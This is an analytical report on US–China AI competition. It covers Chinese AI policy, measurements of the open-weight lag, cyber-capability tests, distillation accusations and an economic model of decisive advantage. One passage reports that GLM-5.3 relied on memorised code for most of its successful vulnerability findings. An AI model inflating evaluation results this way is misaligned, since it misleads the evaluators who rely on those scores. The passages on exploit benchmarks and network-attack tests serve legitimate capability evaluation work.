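In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He thinks they see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve many industries and services. He describes Chinese companies and officials as racing simultaneously to make models efficient, get them into use, and build them into physical machines.

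Chinese companies compete on efficiency mostly because they lack chips. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only some of the weights for each token. The companies also store weights in less precise formats, a technique called quantisation. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on a quarter as many chips. American laboratories use the same methods, but Chan says they are much more central to Chinese research.

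The state plays a larger part in adoption. In its 2025 opinion on the "AI+" initiative, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and 90% by the end of the decade. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. An office that opens a chatbot once a month and a factory that reorganises its production around AI might both count, although Ding's theory would predict real gains only from the factory. The targets are still useful evidence of intent, because local officials in China must show progress towards national goals.

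Chinese officials are also funding physical AI. Humanoid robots and other "embodied" AI are a priority in the latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, according to Chan. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to generate training data. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025.

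Rhodium Group sees a platform strategy here, though at a different layer from the one most Americans worry about. China shows that a technology works at home, then uses that success to shape international standards in favour of Chinese companies. Its regulators have begun allocating radio spectrum and proposing standards for connected industries. A developing country that buys Chinese factory robots and network equipment could come to depend on China whichever language model it uses. The strategy depends on foreign governments letting the equipment in, and Rhodium thinks American allies could leave China with expensive spare capacity by agreeing on security standards that exclude Chinese equipment.

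China's most concentrated effort is in semiconductors. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past foreign controls. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy, although commercial use is probably years away. Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chan thinks American controls caused much of this urgency. Both strategies need chips, so the programme doesn't show which one Beijing prefers.

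### Does Beijing want AGI?

Some evidence counts against Chan's claim. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence". But the instruction came a few months after the launch of ChatGPT and the Chinese term is ambiguous, so the Politburo may have meant something closer to chatbots than to superintelligence.

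Several company leaders are clearer about their ambitions. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. Rhodium Group reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, recommitted his company to AGI in a July memo to employees, and concludes that China has not abandoned the frontier race. But a company's plans for AGI should not be taken as government policy in China, any more than in the United States.

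Public plans are also limited evidence, because a government could keep an AGI programme secret. Beijing's choices when an AGI race conflicts with another aim are better evidence, and the H200 decision was one such choice. Chinese developers had complained for years that a lack of chips held them back, but when Washington offered them hundreds of thousands of better ones, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected the contest to be decided within two or three years would probably have taken the chips. Beijing may still want AGI eventually, and it may have feared depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again, but either explanation implies that it expects a long contest.

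Spending also suggests that Beijing is not racing for AGI. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If Beijing were racing, it would have a strong reason to narrow this gap by pooling money and chips in one or two laboratories. It has a large fund it could use for this, but robots are among the fund's main targets.

Rhodium Group expects China to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos within months and thinks the prospect is already reviving Beijing's interest in regulating frontier models.

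### How open Beijing wants its models to be

Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, began publishing model weights before the government had a policy on it. The State Council later endorsed the practice in its AI+ opinion, which supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. Xi Jinping has since encouraged open source without conditions. Other parts of the state are more cautious. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them.

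The clearest attempt to use the companies' models in foreign policy came on 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In Shanghai, with the UN secretary-general present, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which will have its headquarters there. Homeland Security News Wire sees the organisation as a way to spread Chinese open models abroad, but warns that it could also ration them. China cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could decide which countries get training, technical help and early access to new models.

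In October the commerce ministry proposed more direct controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could keep using them through websites, apps and APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It would therefore make publishing weights easier than installing a closed model in a foreign data centre, which favours the open strategy. But officials could still block a release by refusing the licence. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

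Companies can also choose to keep their models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, and claimed that it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's prediction in May that Chinese companies would start to keep their best models private. But the launch may not mark a change, because Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing other Qwen models. Alibaba's reason is probably commercial. Chan observes that American companies earn far more money directly from their models because they charge for access, and a Chinese company that catches up with them has more to sell.

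### How far each country fits

The Chinese government's approach fits Ding's adoption strategy better than the other two. Its largest visible commitments are to using AI across the economy, putting AI into machines, and making its own chips. Its interest in platform dominance is growing, but the government has mostly relied on models that companies gave away because they were short of chips and customers. If those companies found it more profitable to close their best models, Beijing would have to decide whether it valued openness enough to pay for it or require it, and its actions so far don't show what it would choose.

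The American government has not bet on closed AGI either. It has not started the kind of national project Aschenbrenner predicted, and it has abolished its standing control on closed weights. Its chip controls are part of the frontier strategy and are its most forceful policy, but they are inconsistent. Companies are the ones betting on scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, though some of that pays for serving customers.

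The United States has stated both ambitions more clearly than it has funded them. Chan asks for faster permits and grid connections for data centres, incentives for American laboratories to publish strong open models, and computing power for university researchers. Frontier training needs the electricity most urgently. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over the past four years it has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

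## How long a frontier lead lasts

Between April and June 2026, Bessent and Sacks gave estimates of the American lead over China ranging from three to nine months. Testers have published figures of two to eight months for that year's models. The testers often looked at the same models, so much of their disagreement comes from their methods.

### Points, months and abilities

The easiest way to measure a lead is to subtract one model's benchmark score from another's. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models of April at 54 points on its index, 6 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it is hard to say how much a 6-point difference matters. The nonprofit Mozilla averages the gap between closed and open models over several benchmarks. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found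 a gap of 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, almost none in February 2025, and 3.3 points in its July 2026 report. Scores bunch together as models approach 100%, so the gap can shrink just because the tests have become too easy.

Measuring the gap in time avoids some of these problems. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the research engineer Sebastian Raschka does this for open-weight models. He counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. He uses one fixed version of Artificial Analysis' scoring because the company often revises its main index. By this measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was 130.

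The measured lead also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days although neither model had changed. Suppose open models typically match a score 90 days late, and a new open leader appears every 60 days. The lag then runs from 90 days to 150 and averages 120, or four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also reports an average lag of four months since January, measured on Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

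Mozilla estimates the gap between open and closed models using data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete half the time. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The US government's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrow a method from school examinations. They treat models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assume that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

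$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. In May 2026 CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400} \approx 14$, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. CAISI then looked for the American model that DeepSeek most resembled. It was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

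### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference between those results and CAISI's. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro was much further behind on two non-public tests, scoring 44% against 78% on PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another language, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, which makes it harder to dismiss these results as an American agency choosing tests that favor American models.

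*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. In Moonshot's launch tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind Fable overall.

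A developer can get such results without cheating, because published questions end up in training data and companies train on the kinds of task that buyers look up. The security firm Irregular asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Code the model remembered contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Memorization makes every score less reliable, but it distorts the measured lead only if one side's models rely on it more.

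Chinese models do not always do worse on unfamiliar tests, either. In November the Israeli firm A Security built web applications with hidden vulnerabilities for a comparison, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application had only 14 vulnerabilities, and the comparison included no Anthropic model.

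The gap also varies by ability. Open models trail by about seven months on a test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four on a general index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A model's apparent distance from the frontier can also change greatly with the test used. Kimi K3 ranked second on the Vals AI index at its launch in July, according to Interconnects. By early September it ranked tenth on a newer version of that index, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

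None of these methods captures models that a developer keeps to itself. If an American laboratory uses its best model internally for three months before release, and a Chinese laboratory holds its own back for two weeks, a public gap of four months means a real gap of six and a half. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. That would shrink the public gap even if the gap in research stayed the same. Raschka's method leaves out models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

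### The gap in hacking ability

Cyber skills have been tested most carefully, partly because governments want to know how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need a decade of experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February.

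The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and because a model may stall when it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI's internal tests in 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months.

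Using CAISI's own tests, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6. But it put the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months. Zhipu, which is called Z.ai abroad, had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. The model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview.

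The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which has 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

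### Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

That gap closed quickly on at least one test. In September 2026 an American developer reported that GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had launched in August, could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited GLM-5.3 in a joint report. They concluded that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

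The figures match Anthropic's tests, described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had always failed. Anthropic sells closed models and has asked for tests of open ones, so it had an interest in raising concerns about GLM-5.3, although the result also makes its own lead look short.

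Even so, matching Mythos Preview did not mean matching the frontier in September. Both models succeeded far less often in Anthropic's test than the leaders had in the joint government test two months earlier. Either newer American models had moved well past Mythos Preview by July, or the testers' set-ups differed too much for their success rates to be compared. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate and not identical assessment. The same article gives the US government's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The committees' six-month rule is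 therefore wrong on one important test and roughly right on a broader one, but it was never a safe margin on either.

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models since January, general index | 4 months |
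| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, cyber | about 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release, fixed general index | 2 months |

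AISI's figures for the lead fell between 2025 and 2026, while the lead on Epoch AI's general index grew by a month. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that the lead had ranged from 6 to 18 months since the start. He was struck by how stable it had been, given the open developers' much smaller budgets.

### How followers catch up

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the narrowing gap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three American security agencies made a similar accusation in September. In November the House committees went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. Reuters reported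 that month that one American official regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

These accusations are good evidence that copying took place on a large scale, but they don't show how much it helped. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied data. The test results give some indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so strong in general and so weak at exploits. American models often refuse to write exploits for ordinary customers, so a model trained on their answers would have seen few examples.

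GLM-5.3 is evidence on the other side. Zhipu could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview through fraudulent accounts, because Anthropic had not sold it to the public. Axios reported that the company instead let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that the model has the same pre-trained base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Zhipu might still have learned from weaker public models such as Opus 4.8, but it seems to have closed the remaining gap to Mythos Preview's score mostly by itself, in about two months.

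Published research helps followers in a less controversial way. A laboratory that reads about a method can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Chinese companies publish too, so American laboratories also benefit. Moonshot, for example, described a change to how a network's layers pass information to later ones. The new design performed as well as the usual one with 20% less training compute, and any American laboratory can now try it.

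Costs also fall for everyone. At the halving rate that RAND estimated, a follower eight months behind needs half as much compute as the leader did to reach the same performance. Running models gets cheaper too. Mozilla found that a million tokens of GPT-4-level output cost about $20 three years ago and $0.40 by mid-2026, which makes it easier to have a model generate its own training data or practise a task thousands of times. These savings give followers little advantage in reaching *new* levels of performance, though, because the leader benefits from them too.

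The last route is through American chips. Anthropic cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips it could not legally buy, and it quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese developers rented many of their other American chips abroad, a practice Washington restricted only in November 2026. The chips also matter for distillation because, as Anthropic points out, a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to learn from stolen answers.

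### The compute gap

The best argument that the American lead will grow is the gap in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also add to the American supply with chips they design themselves. Huawei cannot get the most advanced chipmaking machines, and China does not yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need.

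The gap also shows in individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work.

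These ratios are hard to reconcile with the measured lag. At RAND's halving rate, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute should be about $8\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 31$ months behind, and one with 4% about 37 months. By the same rate, a lag of four to eight months implies that the leader uses only 1.4 to 2 times as much compute. Part of the explanation is that the totals don't measure how much compute each developer uses for training. Nvidia's output serves customers worldwide, several American laboratories divide their share, and much of that share goes to answering requests rather than training. Chinese developers have trained on Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. A fair comparison would be between the largest American and Chinese training runs, but outsiders can only estimate the size of each.

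The rest of the explanation must be that followers learn from leaders, legally or not, or that more compute adds less ability than it once did. Anthropic rejects the second explanation because it thinks having more compute also leads to better methods. If Anthropic is right, the main effect of the compute gap has yet to appear, since the data centres that laboratories are now building will train models in 2027 and 2028.

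Lambert expects the closed laboratories to keep a different sort of advantage. Their best models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible, which open models later learn to do more cheaply, so open models are always catching up. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed laboratories might also pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. A company that only publishes weights gets little of that feedback, because most copies of its model run on other firms' servers.

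### America's lead over China and the closed lead over open models

Most of the figures above compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so they combine the gap between open and closed models with the gap between China and America, and the two need not change together. In July 2024 the best open model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind another American company's model on Raschka's measure. After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, Chinese companies took the lead in open models, though America still leads overall. By the end of that year none of the open models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia was as good as the best Chinese ones, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Amazon's Ergo, one of the more recent American attempts, was 175 days behind the closed frontier on release.

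The two gaps could soon diverge. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, and if Moonshot and Zhipu also kept their best models closed, the open gap would widen without China falling further behind. If an American laboratory published the weights of a near-frontier model, the open gap would shrink at once, though Chinese developers would probably catch up a little too by studying them.

The measured lag also depends on which date is used. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and had not published its weights four days later. The announcement date is the right one for measuring China's lag, while the open lag depends on when anyone can download the model. RedMonk found that these delays are getting longer and that companies increasingly withhold weights for commercial reasons rather than for safety. If the delays keep growing, the usual figures for open models will increasingly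 overstate how far behind China is.

The gap is much larger than the headline figure for anyone running an open model on a single server or chip. Kimi K3 needs dozens of chips, so a hospital with one server would have to rent it by the token or run a weaker model. Mozilla put the best open model that fits on a single server 10 index points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below.

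### Measurements to watch through 2028

The most useful figure would be the lag between the best American and best Chinese models, open or closed, on unpublished tests. CAISI's method comes closest to measuring this. Anthropic expects an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington blocks both distillation and access to illicit chips. If officials largely do both and the lag on those tests is still four to eight months at the end of 2027, Anthropic's case for the strategy would be much weaker.

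The November 2026 rule on rented chips should provide early evidence. Chinese developers had trained most of their 2026 models before it took effect, so any slowdown would show up in models released from about mid-2027. Longer gaps between major Chinese releases would be evidence of a slowdown even before anyone tested the models. If there is no slowdown, either Chinese companies have found other chips or they need fewer than the compute ratios suggest.

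Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Starting from a lag of 4.4 months, open models would catch up in under 11 months at those rates, around the summer of 2027. That seems unlikely, because copying a leader is easier than passing it and because Mozilla campaigns for open models. But if open models' doubling time has not lengthened by then, the lead is shrinking.

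Tests of new abilities will be a better measure of the lead than average scores. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By September, GLM-5.3 had repeated part of it on ExploitBench. The Last Ones, which tests long, multi-step work, is a harder comparison. By July, the strongest closed models had finished it in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 had finished it in one. If a Chinese model finishes it as reliably as the closed models by early 2027, that would mean a lag of about six months on the kind of work where the gap has been widest.

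It would also help if laboratories disclosed when they finished training each model. Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the lead has shrunk or the leading laboratories are waiting longer to release their models.

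## Whether a lead becomes lasting power

The American lead over China is a few months on most measures, and its strategic value depends on whether it grows or fades. In the extreme case, it would grow into the decisive strategic advantage that Aschenbrenner argued for. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Sceptics reply that rivals always copy the leader's technology, as they did with British machinery and American semiconductors.

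Some writers think a leader could stay ahead even if AI improves gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in 2019, and in 2025 Tom Davidson argued that a country might come to dominate simply because its economy outgrew everyone else's. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models this economic route mathematically. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which a lead in AI reinforces itself, so that the income gap keeps widening and no policy available to the follower can close it. The definition covers only wealth and leaves open whether a much richer country could or would dominate others by force.

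### How the model works

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single good with capital, human workers and AGI, which Sytsma assumes can do any job a person can. The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI ($\Delta x$), in how widely its economy uses AI ($\Delta z$), in the hardware that runs it ($\Delta h$), and in ordinary capital such as factories. Together these determine the income gap ($\Delta y$). The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the blocs are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Three equations give the yearly change in the AI gaps:

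$$\Delta\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h$$

The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The $\lambda$ terms are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks when nothing else acts on it. They are normally negative, because the follower copies methods, buys similar products and builds its own data centres. A value of −0.14 halves a gap about every five years. Recursive self-improvement enters the model as a positive $\lambda_x$, which makes the quality gap widen by itself.

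The other terms connect the gaps. People use better AI more ($\rho$), and a bloc that uses AI more learns how to improve it ($\beta$). Higher income pays for chips and data centres ($\mu$). A bloc that wants to run more AI than its hardware allows has to limit its use ($\tau$), and it learns only from the AI it runs. A lead in quality can therefore produce leads in use, income and hardware, which can in turn improve quality.

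Imitation erodes the lead at every stage, so the lead compounds only if the feedback loop adds more than imitation removes. Without recursive self-improvement, and with plenty of hardware, the lead compounds when $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. If hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, the condition becomes $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$. Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot by itself stop a lead in quality and use from compounding.

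### One lead, with and without enough chips

Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario shows how close the two outcomes can be. All three gaps fade at 15% a year, and the links between them are moderate ($\beta = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $\mu = 0.05$).

| | What the circle adds | What imitation takes away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of hardware** | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.080 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | The lead compounds |
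| **Hardware is short** | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015 | The lead fades |

In this scenario hardware does run short, because demand for AI grows faster than the data centres do. The gap then shrinks by about 2% a year and takes 32 years to halve, so it would hardly seem temporary to the follower.

The follower would also lose its protection if the leader raised $\mu$ only slightly, from 0.05 to a little above 0.064, because the lead would then start to compound. Sytsma considers values of $\mu$ between 0.003 and 0.1, which he matches roughly to a country putting between 0.3% and 10% of its output into AI infrastructure each year. On that reading, the leader would need to raise its spending from 5% of output to about 6.4%. Actual spending is well below this. The $650 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is about 2% of American output.

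Another scenario, the "development flywheel", has faster imitation (20% a year) but much stronger learning from use, with $\beta$ and $\rho$ both at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 0.1. Here the income ratio squares every four and a half years. A leader that began 50% richer would be 2.25 times as rich after four and a half years, about 5 times after nine, and 100 times after about sixteen. Even this lead would fade if $\mu$ fell below about 0.036, or 3.6% of output.

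### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the right parameter values for AGI, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer than the follower, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the rest, the lead compounded so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer after 20 years.

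A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When capital adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but the share in which the lead faded stayed near 20%. If the model is right, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would widen the gap in cases where a lead compounds, but would not make a lead less likely to fade.

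The 50% figure mostly reflects the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assumed recursive self-improvement. Of these, 1,942 reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. In 80 of those 82 runs, the leader got there by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two by learning from use. The leader can therefore reach dominance by economic routes in the model, but the outcome depends almost entirely on whether AI speeds up its own development and whether the leader can keep the gains.

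The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a chain of guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI in the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4-1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

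The result would be zero if rivals learned everything the leader's automated researchers discovered. The calculation also gives a fixed yearly increase in the gap, whereas $\lambda_x$ multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's AI is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

Sytsma's online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap with recursive self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. A few runs with self-improvement took three years. The model gives little support to a government that expects to settle the contest in two or three years.

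Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and hardware expansion together. Its strongest form prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without recursive self-improvement, but in only 12% of cases with it. Limiting the leader's sales through standards and procurement rules prevented such a gap in at most 19% of cases without recursive self-improvement and 1% with it. Weak measures taken early generally worked better than strong ones taken late.

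In these tests the follower acts against the leader. With American chip controls, the leader acts against the follower. In the model these controls would appear as slower imitation, which helps a lead last. The model also has no third countries, so the weak result for sales restrictions doesn't show that a platform abroad is worth little. Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control, and that imitation doesn't speed up as the gap grows. He notes that if imitation did speed up, a runaway gap would eventually level off, though at a very large size.

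### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The evidence on recursive self-improvement comes mostly from the companies that would benefit from it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment.

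About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression, telling the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to build their successors and that this was behind the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by then, so its research may have sped up in the meantime. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not quantify the effect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also expected to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from more chips. The October finding is stronger evidence because it rests on a measurement and goes against the company's interest in impressing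 investors.

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarises more detailed figures published by Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the gain, because more code is not necessarily better code.

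Anthropic also gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents nearly solved the problem in 800 hours of combined work. That is better evidence of automated research than a count of lines of code. Still, people chose the problem, and choosing problems may be the hardest part of research to automate.

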